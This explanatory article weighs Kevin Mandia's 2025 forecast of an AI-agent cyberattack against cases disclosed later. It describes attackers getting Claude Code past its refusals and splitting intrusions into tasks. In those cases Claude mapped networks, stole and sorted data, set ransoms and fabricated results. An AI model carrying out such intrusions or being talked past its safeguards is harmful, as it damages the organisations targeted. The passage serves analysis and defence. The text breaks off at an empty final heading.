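# Kevin Mandia's 2025 prediction that an AI-agent cyberattack would go unrecognised

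## What did Mandia predict, and how was it reported?

Kevin Mandia is an American cybersecurity executive and investor, best known for founding Mandiant, a company that investigates computer break-ins. In late April 2025 he told a reporter that an "AI-agent-enabled" cyberattack was about a year away, and that people would probably not know AI was behind it. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, choosing and carrying out a series of steps with little human input. A criminal can leave an agent to explore a network, act on what it finds and go on to the next step, whereas an ordinary chatbot only supplies text, such as a fraudulent email, and leaves the rest to the criminal.

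Mandia works in incident response, the investigation and repair of computer break-ins, usually by a specialist firm working from the victim's records. He started in the United States Air Force as a computer security officer at the Pentagon and then became a cybercrime investigator there, according to Google Cloud's *Kevin Mandia*, an official biography. In 2004 he founded the firm that became Mandiant. The security company FireEye bought it in 2013, Mandia became FireEye's chief executive in 2016, and Google bought the business, by then renamed Mandiant, for $5.4 billion in 2022. He stepped down on 31 May 2024 and stayed on as an adviser, as CRN reported in *Kevin Mandia Stepping Down As CEO At Google-Owned Mandiant*. He then turned to Ballistic Ventures, an investment firm for security start-ups that he had co-founded in 2021. It had raised $660 million, according to Bloomberg's *Mandiant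 Founder Aims to Impose Costs on Hackers in VC Role*. At the time of the interview, he had two decades of experience with evidence from break-ins and a financial interest in companies that sell protection against them. That interest grew in late 2025, when he launched Armadin, which uses AI to attack its clients' systems to find weak points. SecurityWeek listed Ballistic among Armadin's investors.

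The interview took place on the sidelines of the RSA Conference, the security industry's annual gathering in San Francisco. The 2025 meeting was the 34th and drew more than 44,000 people to over 400 sessions, according to ITPro's *RSAC Conference 2025 live* (2025). In the opening keynote, conference chairman Hugh Thompson said that "agentic AI", meaning AI that works as an agent, was by far the most prominent term in the organisers' data on what security workers cared about. Mandia was therefore discussing the conference's main theme, which would have been familiar to attendees.

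### The wording of the forecast

Sam Sabin interviewed Mandia and published the interview on 13 May 2025 in two nearly identical forms, the Axios article *Mandiant founder warns of AI-powered cyberattacks* and an edition of the newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity*. The article opens with the forecast that the world is "only a year away from an AI-agent-enabled cyberattack", then gives Mandia's warning that "chances are we won't even know an AI tool was the perpetrator". Neither phrase is in quotation marks in the article. Both are Sabin's paraphrases, so the wording could change between versions, and the newsletter (Sabin, 2025) has "the world won't even know" instead of "we won't even know".

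Mandia's published quotation is weaker than Sabin's paraphrase. "Everybody's going to look at that, wonder how that got done," he told Sabin, "and it's probably AI behind it." He describes people puzzled by an attack and offers AI as the likely explanation, but he leaves open whether they later work that out. The paraphrase is closer to a prediction that they never will. Mandia may well have said something stronger in a part of the conversation that Sabin summarised, but the quotation supports only the weaker claim.

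It is also unclear whether the one-year timeframe was Mandia's own estimate. In the newsletter, Sabin explained that the interview was part of a "monthly-ish series" in which well-known security figures "share one prediction for the next year", so Mandia may have chosen a prediction to fit that period. The article omits this explanation, and its readers would naturally assume that he had estimated for himself when the attack would come, as he may have done. Neither version shows how he arrived at the timeframe, and he gave no probability.

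The start date is fairly firm. The conference ran from 28 April to 1 May 2025, according to Recorded Future, a security company that exhibited there. Axios reported in mid-May that the conversation took place "last month", which places it between 28 and 30 April. A year from then ends in late April 2026, or in mid-May 2026 if counted from publication.

Mandia's forecast concerns whether anyone establishes that an AI agent carried out the attack. His remark that "everybody's going to look at that" implies that the attack itself would be noticed. Recognising an agent's involvement is separate from what security specialists call attribution, which means naming the person, group or state responsible. Investigators could name the gang behind an intrusion without learning that it used an agent, or find clear signs of an agent without knowing who launched it. Mandiant built much of its reputation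 on attribution. ITPro's *‘China has almost doubled their aggression in cyber’* recounts the company's 2013 report on a hacking group it called APT1, which listed 141 victims and gave evidence linking the group to the Chinese military.

### Six claims

The interview contains six claims, each of which could come true or fail independently of the others. The table shows the reporter's wording alongside any direct quotes from Mandia.

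| Claim | Reporter's paraphrase | Mandia's quoted words |
|---|---|---|
| It happens within about a year | "only a year away" | none |
| An AI agent enables it | "AI-agent-enabled cyberattack" | none |
| AI's role probably goes unrecognised | "we won't even know an AI tool was the perpetrator" | "it's probably AI behind it" |
| Criminals do it first, not states | likely from "the cyber criminal side of the world" | "the criminal element is doing that R&D as well" |
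| The first attempt is rough | true of "the first iteration of any new attack style" | "a bit sloppy" |
| The model is a less controlled one | models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other popular companies "aren't likely to be involved" | "some model that's somewhere out there that's less controlled" |

Mandia expected an AI-agent attack within a year, sooner than some others who forecast one. In January 2025 Goldilock, a British security start-up with NATO backing, predicted that malicious software built around AI agents would become a reality in about two years, according to Axios' *AI will supercharge cyber weapons within two years, experts warn* (2025). That is probably the "by 2027" forecast that Sabin mentioned alongside Mandia's. In March, six weeks or so before the interview, experts were split between those who expected such software in less than two years and those who thought hackers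 had little reason to change their methods, as Axios reported in *Malware's AI time bomb* (2025). Mandiant, which Mandia had founded and since left, had at that point never responded to an attack involving truly autonomous AI. "I'm actually not worried about any of that right now," said Charles Carmakal, its chief technology officer. Carmakal was talking about the present and Mandia about the year ahead, so their statements do not strictly contradict each other.

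The word "enabled" is broad because it doesn't specify how much of the work the agent has to do. It covers a fully automated attack, in which no human directs any stage after launch, as well as an intrusion in which people chose the target, checked on progress and took over at the difficult moments. A phishing email from a chatbot would not count, because no agent is involved. In the same interview, Mandia said that criminals were surely already using an AI agent to automate online fraud. If so, the attack he expected a year later must have been something larger than the first criminal use of an agent, presumably an intrusion serious enough to get the whole industry's attention.

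The claim about sloppiness is the hardest of the six to interpret. Mandia was describing new styles of attack in general, so the reader has to apply the remark to AI-agent attacks. He also gave no measure of sloppiness. It might include an intrusion that fails against most of its targets, or one that succeeds but leaves obvious traces.

"Less controlled" is also vague. The most obvious candidate is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run privately, but Mandia did not use that term, or "open source", in any of the published quotations. A commercial service that does little to police its customers would fit his words just as well. He did rule out, or at least call unlikely, a model from one of the leading companies, because he thought their safeguards were "pretty darn good" at refusing.

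One attack can fit some of these claims and contradict others. If a government's hackers used a well-guarded commercial model to carry out an agent-run intrusion within the year, the attack would count towards Mandia's claims about the timing and the use of an agent, but against his claims about the culprit and the model. The AI company Anthropic disclosed a case close to this, involving its own model, in November 2025. The claims about who first used an agent, how clumsily, and with which model can be checked only in cases where somebody has already recognised that AI was involved.

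### The keynote at the same conference

Mandia also spoke to a much larger audience that week than one reporter. On 30 April, he and Nicole Perlroth, an author and former cybersecurity journalist, gave a keynote called "Cybersecurity Year-in-Review and The Future Ahead". That morning, ITPro told readers to expect predictions for the coming year. If Mandia made the AI-agent forecast in public, the keynote would have been the natural place to do it.

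The published accounts of the talk do not contain the AI-agent prediction. The fullest, ITPro's *RSAC Conference day three*, reports that Mandia and Perlroth focused heavily on China, which Mandia said had "almost doubled their aggression in cyber". He predicted a rise in cybercrime, but attributed it to geopolitical tension, economic trouble and governments that shelter hackers from extradition. He also admitted that he had been wrong for years about basic security hygiene, such as installing fixes promptly, which he now thought would prevent some of the most damaging breaches. AI came up mainly as a help to defenders with shrinking budgets, with Mandia saying, "If you have to operate doing more with less, the AI race is on."

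That second account also includes a claim that is easy to misattribute to Mandia, that AI agents can execute attack sequences 47 times faster than human operators. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, made the claim in a different session, citing research from MIT. The organisers' recap, Sanchez's *One Community, Many Voices*, mentions the Mandia keynote under a heading about AI, but relays advice on leadership and on getting departments to work together during a breach.

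The interview is the only published source for the forecast. The closest Mandia came to it in the reported keynote was a warning, unrelated to AI, that organisations without good control over user identities could already have intruders and not know it. None of the keynote accounts is a transcript, so he may have said more on stage than the reporters wrote down. But the conference was preoccupied with agents, and a prediction of an AI-agent attack within a year would have been an obvious headline, so it is hard to believe that every reporter would have left it out.

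### How the wording changed

Writers who repeated the forecast in the following weeks relied on the interview but altered the forecast. Nine days after the interview was published, the security vendor Anvilogic released a summary, *Experts Warn of Imminent AI Agent Use in Real-World Cyberattacks* (2025), which said the use of generative AI in hacking "could reach a tipping point within the next year". That describes a trend, whereas Mandia, as Sabin reported him, was talking about an attack. Anvilogic also attributed the "first observed use" of the new tactics to criminals, two sentences after saying that AI's presence will go undetected, and it is not clear how both could be true of the same attack. The summary also replaced "less controlled" with "open-source or poorly secured models", a reasonable guess at Mandia's meaning but not something he is quoted as saying.

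Neeve, which sells security for smart buildings, shortened the timeframe to months in the headline of its newsletter, *AI Attacks Months Away*, but gave it as about one year in the first bullet point. That bullet point also called the coming attacks "sophisticated", which is nearly the opposite of a first attempt that is "a bit sloppy".

The largest change came in June, when TechSpective's opinion piece *The AI Arms Race* (2025) gave the forecast as "AI-powered cyberattacks within a year". This version omitted the agent and the expectation that nobody would recognise AI's part. The piece then argued that the data "shows we're already there", citing as proof the use of language models by Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups for research and for writing phishing messages. These cases are good evidence for the shortened forecast but almost no evidence for the original, because people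 were using AI as an assistant.

In September 2025 John Watters, formerly a leading executive at Mandiant, predicted that an "untraceable" attack, run entirely by an autonomous AI agent and tailored to a flaw unique to its victim, was only months away. A hurried reader could easily confuse this with Mandia's prediction, because Axios' *Cybersecurity industry preps for autonomous AI attacks* (2025) ends with a link to the Mandia interview. Watters's prediction is far stricter, since it requires that the agent do everything and that the attack be impossible to trace. Axios also cautioned that Watters was "not exactly a neutral observer", because he ran a start-up selling defences against this threat. The May article had named Mandia's investment firm without a similar caution.

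After that the forecast largely dropped out of the news, even when events gave reporters a reason to recall it. When Anthropic made its disclosure in November 2025, Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) mentioned only that unnamed experts had put fully autonomous attacks "12 to 18 months away", a longer horizon than Mandia's for a more demanding kind of attack. Three months later Axios interviewed him again, as one of seven security figures asked what the first major AI-enabled attack would look like. He expected "the big one" to strike a few specific targets or a single industry, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Neither he nor his interviewer brought up the earlier prediction there. In March 2026, back at the RSA Conference and now running Armadin, he said company directors had always wanted to know after a security test how likely the demonstrated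 attack was to happen for real. "But with AI, it's 100 percent," he said, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be ‘insane’* (2026).

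## Why did he expect it?

Mandia gave Axios four reasons, each in a sentence or two. He argued that criminals must be researching AI because legitimate firms were, and that criminals had adopted automation early in the past. He also thought that states such as China would let others make the first clumsy attempt, and that the big AI companies' safeguards would push attackers towards less controlled models. These reasons concern when the attack would come, who would launch it and what kind of model they would use, but none directly explains why AI's part in it would go unnoticed.

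### Criminals and automation

Mandia told Axios that "there is enough R&D happening right now on how to use AI" for criminals to be doing the same. He gave no example of a criminal group's research, but inferred it from other people's. The inference is plausible, since criminals can use many of the same models and read the same published work. But a gang could experiment with agents for years before one worked well enough to rely on, and Mandia gave no reason in his published remarks for expecting this to take about twelve months.

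Later events suggest that attackers may not have needed a research programme. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Mandiant and published on 30 October 2026, advises on defending against intruders who use ARTEX and similar agent-based penetration-testing frameworks. Penetration testing means attacking an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find the weak points. Just over two weeks later, Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*, described Google as the latest prominent organisation to raise the alarm about such tools. This evidence supports Mandia's reasoning better than anything he offered in 2025, because attackers who can pick up a working tool can skip the research. But it came eighteen months after the interview, so it is little help in judging his timing.

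As evidence that criminals automate early, Mandia cited a 2001 case in which, by Axios' summary, the FBI arrested two Russian hackers who had scripted eBay purchases with stolen credit cards. The case is real, but the arrests came in 2000. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Computer Hacker Convicted by Jury* (2001), Vasiliy Gorshkov and Alexey Ivanov, both from Chelyabinsk, arrived in Seattle on 10 November that year to meet Invita, a computer security start-up that the FBI had invented. Undercover agents posing as its staff recorded Gorshkov talking about the pair's hacking, then arrested both men. In October 2001 a federal jury convicted Gorshkov on 20 counts of conspiracy, computer crime and fraud. The department later announced that a judge had sentenced him to 36 months in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $700,000 in restitution.

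The men had automated a long chain of small frauds. Their programs opened thousands of anonymous email accounts at services such as Hotmail, then created matching PayPal accounts with random identities and stolen cards. Other programs rigged eBay auctions so that the men were both seller and winning bidder and could pay themselves with other people's money. The two computers they had left in Russia held details of more than 56,000 credit cards.

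This is a good precedent for criminals' willingness to automate, but a weaker one for their use of agents. Gorshkov's programs carried out a scheme that people had already worked out, whereas an agent inside an unfamiliar network has to decide what to do next from what it finds there. The FBI's *Chasing Down International Hack Attacks* (2003) describes the two men as "project managers" for a team of hackers who broke into dozens of computers across the United States. They had automated the fraud but, as far as the published accounts show, left the break-ins to people. Mandia's forecast required criminals to hand over much of the break-in as well, and a case from 2001 isn't evidence that the tools for doing so were nearly ready. He also claimed that criminals already had an agent running the modern equivalent of the eBay scheme, but his only published support for this was the phrase "trust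 me".

### Who would go first, and with which model

Mandia expected states to wait, presumably because they have more to lose than criminal gangs do. A gang that tries an unreliable tool on a hundred companies can accept ninety failures, but a spy agency whose AI agent sets off an alarm may lose access that took years to gain. States also had less need to hurry, since their hackers had long had the advantage without AI, as Axios pointed out in November 2025.

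But governments have more money and more skilled staff, and they can risk a clumsy tool on targets they don't much mind losing. In early 2026, Axios asked its readers to describe the first major AI-enabled attack. Thomas Richards, who leads infrastructure security testing at UltraViolet Cyber, replied that only a nation-state would have the resources for a large one. Axios' *What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like* (2026) printed his answer alongside others that pointed to criminals. By then there was already evidence against Mandia's argument. In September 2025, less than five months after the interview, Anthropic detected a Chinese group using the company's own coding agent against roughly thirty targets, and it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

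That campaign also counts against his argument about safeguards, which was sensible but incomplete. Axios reported that Mandia thought the leading models were good at blocking "blatant" violations. A model can refuse an obvious request for help with a crime, but much of what an intruder does is also routine work for a penetration tester, and an AI company can't block all of it without turning away lawful customers.

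He also did not mention that attackers might prefer the better models. Safeguards give an attacker a reason to use another model, but that model has to be capable enough for the attack. In March 2026 Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, was still predicting that Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen would catch up with the American ones. Once they did, he told CyberScoop, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" would have the abilities of an elite vulnerability researcher. If Stamos was right about the gap, an ambitious attacker in 2025 had good reason to try the American models first, despite their safeguards.

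### The missing argument

Axios reports no explicit argument from Mandia for his prediction that people probably wouldn't know AI was behind the attack. His career suggests one, but the explanation that follows is an interpretation, not something he is quoted as saying.

A victim's records of logins, commands and copied files can show in detail what an intruder did, but much less about how the intruder chose to do it. A command may leave the same log entry whether a person or an agent issued it. Clients pay incident responders to find out how the intruder got in, what is missing and whether the intruder is still there, and responders can answer those questions without asking whether software made the decisions. After two decades of such investigations, Mandia could reasonably have expected his profession to miss an agent, or not to look for one.

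The eBay case fits this reading, although he didn't use it to make this point. A few days after the arrests, FBI agents connected to the two computers in Russia over the internet and copied their contents, which showed how the automated fraud worked. Incident responders rarely get to examine the attacker's machines.

Mandia's comment about less controlled models may have been another part of his reasoning, though he didn't draw the connection in his published remarks. If criminals run a model privately, no AI company has logs of what they asked it to do, so no company can spot the attack and announce it. If he had this in mind, his claim that the attack would go unrecognised depended partly on his claim about the model, and an attacker who chose a well-guarded commercial model would weaken both.

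Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, came closer to making the argument explicitly. She told Axios in February 2026 to expect "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy", with attacks that are harder to spot because they blend into normal operations. If an agent does only what human intruders already do, its methods won't reveal that it is an agent. But Easterly was describing attacks that people might overlook altogether, whereas Mandia expected everybody to notice the attack he predicted and wonder how it had happened.

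An incident responder's experience also gives some reason to expect that investigators would recognise an AI-agent attack. Mandiant's work on APT1 suggests that patient investigators can learn a good deal about whoever is behind an attack. A sloppy first attempt, which Mandia also expected, ought to leave them more evidence.

### Wisniewski's objection

The Axios article quotes one dissenter, Chester Wisniewski, a senior security executive at the British cybersecurity company Sophos. He accepted that criminals might already have the capability Mandia described, but thought many of them had no real reason to use it yet because simpler methods still made them money. Cybercriminals are "really lazy", he told Axios, and "we keep leaving our wallets open with large sums of cash in them".

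This is mainly an objection to the timing and to the claim that criminals would go first. A gang may know how to build an agent and still not bother, so research doesn't necessarily lead to use. If profit gives criminals no reason to hurry, the first serious user could well be a government, which wants secrets more than quick money. The objection doesn't affect Mandia's claims about the choice of model or about whether the attack would be recognised.

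Wisniewski's objection has limits even as a point about timing. He was describing most criminals, and Mandia needed only one group to be an exception. Laziness can also lead criminals to automate, as it may have done in Chelyabinsk, where the men wrote programs to open thousands of accounts instead of opening them by hand. The appeal of an agent depends on how much effort it takes to set up compared with the theft it replaces. In 2025 that effort may still have been too great for most gangs. By the following autumn it seemed to be falling, and *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reported a warning from the security company CrowdStrike that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. So the objection looks sound for its time, but it was always likely to weaken as the tools got easier to use.

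### His statements in 2026

Axios interviewed Mandia again for its February 2026 newsletter, this time about a catastrophic attack. He imagined the power failing in a major city or in several Midwestern ones, and named water, communications, health care and transport as other possible targets. He expected so few victims because it made no sense to "burn the resources of the ultimate offense on everything". "The big one" is a different forecast from the 2025 one, because it involves an attacker carefully using a valuable capability rather than a criminal experimenting sloppily.

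Two days later, in Axios' follow-up, *How to protect against a major AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), he said that within five years AI agents would carry out attacks and other agents would defend against them, with few humans involved on either side. The investor Joe Lonsdale also interviewed him for a podcast about the year's threats. According to Lonsdale's summary, Mandia explained how quickly agents had become more productive and sophisticated, and why this was upending cyber defence.

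Mandia gave his most specific explanation at the RSA Conference in March. "It's a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two," he told CyberScoop. He reasoned that one attacker can already make work for millions of defenders, and that speed multiplies this advantage. He said victims would no longer have time to hire a firm like Mandiant and would need systems that could respond by themselves. He was more hopeful about the period "a few years out", if defenders could use attacking agents to train defending ones.

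He also said that the world was seeing "less than 50 percent" of the AI capability of modern states, because "nobody wants to be the first one to open that door". He gave no basis for the figure, and anyone outside an intelligence service would probably struggle to measure it. In 2025 he had thought that states were holding back to let others make the early mistakes, but he now thought that none wanted to be the first to use its full capability. The new explanation is consistent with the Chinese campaign of 2025 if that operation fell well short of what China could do.

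CyberScoop published the interview on 27 March 2026, about a month before his one-year forecast expired, and Mandia still spoke of the main danger as yet to come. "If we let the animal out of the cage today, nobody's ready for it," he said. The two Axios newsletters and the CyberScoop article don't quote him on the 2025 forecast or on whether any incident had fulfilled it, though reporters may not have asked. In the same February newsletter, Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, did cite Anthropic's report as a sign of how easily somebody could turn a model against hospitals.

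### Armadin and his commercial interest

Mandia had money at stake throughout, first through Ballistic Ventures and then through Armadin as well. *Armadin* (2026), a statement by Kleiner Perkins, one of the company's investors, describes a service that continuously probes applications and networks, learns from each attempt and combines the flaws it finds into complete attacks, with human specialists overseeing the work. Kleiner Perkins said it invested because AI was making attackers faster and more creative, and called the product "fighting AI with AI". The more widely customers believe Mandia's warnings, the easier Armadin is to sell. Readers weren't always told about this financial interest. Axios' newsletter of 24 February 2026 introduced him only as the founder of Mandiant, and the follow-up two days later added that he was starting an AI security company.

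Mandia's interest is a good reason to be cautious about claims that only he can vouch for. He told CyberScoop that Armadin's agents could get past a common type of security software in under an hour, and that a test of one of the 150 largest American companies had found serious flaws in every application it covered. Outsiders cannot check the conditions of that test. Even if both claims are accurate, they show what a well-funded team of specialists could build, which is weak evidence of what a criminal gang had managed by then.

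Mandia's business interest is a poor reason to dismiss the forecast. Anyone can look up the eBay case, and the arguments about criminals, states and safeguards don't depend on trusting him. He also made the forecast months before Armadin launched, so he may have started the company because he believed it. Wisniewski and Mandiant's Charles Carmakal both worked for security companies and were calmer than he was, so selling security doesn't reliably make people alarmist. A warning that an attack is near may help Mandia's business, but his praise for OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards has no obvious benefit for it. That praise was one of the judgements the Chinese campaign undercut within months.

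## Did such an attack come within the year?

Attackers used AI agents in serious break-ins during the year after Mandia's interview, and the first well-documented case came to light within about four months. Mandia hadn't said how much of the work an agent would have to do, and the agents' share varies widely among the known cases.

### Data extortion with Claude Code

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code, its AI programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the owners paid. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

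Claude Code carried out much of the operation. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords on the victims' networks, and copied and sorted their files. It wrote the ransom notes and analysed stolen financial records to set the ransoms, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The criminal gave it a written guide to preferred methods, but Anthropic said the model still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. The company did not say whether anyone paid.

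Anthropic has described the human's role in the operation in two ways. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as relayed by OODA Loop. Three months later, Anthropic wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that humans had been "very much still in the loop" and directing the work. Both descriptions could be true if Claude carried out every stage while a person told it what to do next. The later one is probably more accurate, because by then Anthropic could compare the operation with a more autonomous one.

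Although a human directed it, this was an AI-agent-enabled attack in Axios's broad sense. A criminal was behind it, as Mandia had expected, but it came sooner than he thought it would. Anthropic later dated its findings about the operation to June 2025, roughly two months after the interview.

### The Chinese espionage campaign

In the better-known case, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations, and disclosed the operation publicly on 13 November. It labelled the attackers GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

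The attackers had built a framework, a program that split an intrusion into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude Code and kept track of the results. Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases:

1. People chose the targets and got the model to cooperate, despite its training to refuse such work.
2. Claude Code mapped the targets' systems, working on several organisations at once.
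3. It looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, then waited for a person to approve the break-in.
4. Once inside, it collected passwords and other credentials and used them to reach more systems. People authorised access to the most sensitive ones.
5. It searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value, and a person approved the final choice of what to take.
6. It documented the whole operation. The group seems to have passed its access to other teams afterwards.

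In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The company estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of activity that AI did 80–90% of the work overall. It put the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. The percentage refers to "tactical work" in the full report but to the whole campaign in Anthropic's shorter announcement. The narrower claim is safer because people also built the framework, and the percentage may not include that work.

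According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They also fit Mandia's prediction of a "bit sloppy" first attempt fairly well, although some of the campaign's intrusions succeeded.

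Anthropic's announcement originally said that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, so it is still evidence that software was driving the attack. But an ordinary script can work at that speed too, so the pace alone doesn't show how much of the judgement came from the model.

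### Criticism of the November report

Critics questioned how autonomous the campaign had been, and Klein conceded part of the point. "You still need a human operator," he said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. "That's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic." He said the hardest part was building the framework, which people had done. CyberScoop also found at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back for more work. Klein was still worried because he thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

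Others objected that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the technical details that let other organisations search their own systems for the same intruder. He added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jen Easterly credited the company for disclosing the campaign, but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had stepped in. When a US senator expressed alarm at the news, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported. Regulatory capture here means rules that favour the companies already in the market.

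Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This makes it more likely that the company had evidence for its findings, but doesn't let the public check them.

Mandia's forecast was worded so broadly that the dispute over autonomy hardly affects it. The shortage of public evidence is a bigger problem. Mandia expected criminals to carry out the first such attack, so this case counts against him only if Anthropic was right to attribute it to China. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and a list of targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not reveal. The working hours are weak evidence by themselves,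 and outsiders can't assess the overlaps without seeing them.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of model odd. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private system, whereas Anthropic was well placed to notice misuse of Claude. She suspected that the attackers wanted to be seen. That is speculation, but her surprise suggests that Mandia's assumption about less controlled models was reasonable in 2025.

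### The theft of Mexican government data

In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, disclosed that somebody had used Claude to break into Mexican government systems. Its researchers had gained access to the attacker's files, which included long conversations with Claude. They counted 150 gigabytes of stolen data, including documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit didn't name a culprit but doubted that a foreign government was involved.

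Gambit published a fuller account in a technical report in April. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the intrusion reached nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, and that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse data from 305 internal servers, then gave the resulting reports to Claude. Live Science attributed the attack to a small group, but Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) attributed it to a single operator, who typed 1,088 prompts that led to 5,317 commands.

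That is almost five commands for each prompt, so Claude was often taking several steps without further instruction. But the operator also prompted it more than a thousand times, and seems to have been much more closely involved than the humans in the Chinese campaign. The comparison is rough, because a prompt is not necessarily a major decision.

The evidence for an agent is stronger here than in the November case, because an outside company had the attacker's records. Anthropic also investigated Gambit's findings and said it had banned the accounts. The extent of the theft is less certain. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. OpenAI said its tools had refused the hacker's prohibited requests. That is hard to reconcile with Gambit's account of GPT-4.1 sorting the stolen data, unless OpenAI meant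 other requests. Gambit had a reason to want attention, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its first findings. One of its backers was Kleiner Perkins, which also invested in Mandia's Armadin.

AI played a smaller role in some other criminal operations disclosed that spring. Check Point Research described Bissa Scanner, a program for attacking websites in bulk, which had more than 900 confirmed victims. Its operator used Claude Code to maintain the program and pick out the most valuable results, but the scanner itself broke in.

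### A criminal exploit probably developed with AI

On 11 May 2026 Google disclosed that criminals had prepared a zero-day exploit, which is code that uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The flaw let someone with a valid password get past the second login check in a popular tool for managing computers. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, according to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), but Google worked with the maker to disrupt the plan and may have prevented any use of it.

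Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and turn it into a working exploit. It pointed to the code, which had many explanatory notes, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. A model probably wrote the code, but a person could have got the same script by questioning a chatbot and then planned to run the attack by hand. The case is therefore AI-assisted but not clearly agent-driven. There may not have been an attack, in which case nobody can say how much of it an agent would have run.

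The same report contains better evidence of agents. Google described a suspected Chinese-linked group that had used two agent-based tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The tools looked for weaknesses and checked them with little supervision. Google didn't report that the group had broken into either target, so this is evidence of agents only in the early stages of an attack.

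### The cases and Mandia's claims

The table compares the four main cases with five of the six claims in the interview. It leaves out the claim that AI's role would go unrecognised, because somebody recognised AI's role in all four cases.

| Case | Within the year? | Did an agent do the work? | Who was the attacker? | Was it sloppy? | Was the model "less controlled"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, August 2025 | Yes | Yes, with a human directing | A criminal | Little sign of it | No, Claude |
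| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Yes | Yes, with human approval at key points | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Yes, with few successes and invented credentials | No, Claude |
| Mexican data theft, February 2026 | Yes | Largely, with frequent human prompts | Probably a criminal | In part, since the attacker left records within researchers' reach | No, Claude and GPT-4.1 |
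| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Only if the year runs from the article's publication | Not shown | Criminals | In part, with an invented score in the code | Unknown, though Google doubted it was its own Gemini |

Mandia's timing holds up even without the May exploit. Whether criminals went first depends on how much an agent must do on its own. If the August operation qualifies, a criminal attacked a few months before the Chinese state-sponsored group, at least among the known cases. If the agent must work with only occasional human approval, the Chinese group was the first known attacker.

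His expectation about the model was less accurate. In all three break-ins the attackers used Claude, made by one of the two companies whose safeguards he had praised. Claude refused some requests throughout the Mexican operation, but its safeguards didn't stop the attack. However, these are only the cases that became public.

### The stricter test of full automation

None of the four cases was a fully automated attack. People approved the Chinese group's break-ins and wrote more than a thousand prompts in the Mexican case. Mandia's prediction did not require full automation, but much of the later argument about AI attacks has used that stricter standard.

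By that standard, the year ended without a clear example. On 28 April 2026, exactly a year after the 2025 RSA Conference opened, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* that Google had not yet widely observed fully agentic, mass-scale attacks. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work, expected that to change "very, very soon". The report's wording does not rule out a smaller attack or a few isolated cases.

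In September 2026, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026). CyberInsider reported a narrower statement, that Google had not seen attackers run a system that both discovered zero-day flaws and exploited them against real targets without human help. The narrower statement is poor evidence that full automation had not happened, because many intruders don't need a zero-day and an agent could carry out a whole attack using flaws that were already public. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reported that Google did not announce what it called the first fully automated attack until November 2026, about six months after Mandia's year had ended.

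## Could AI's role go unrecognised, and how would anyone know?

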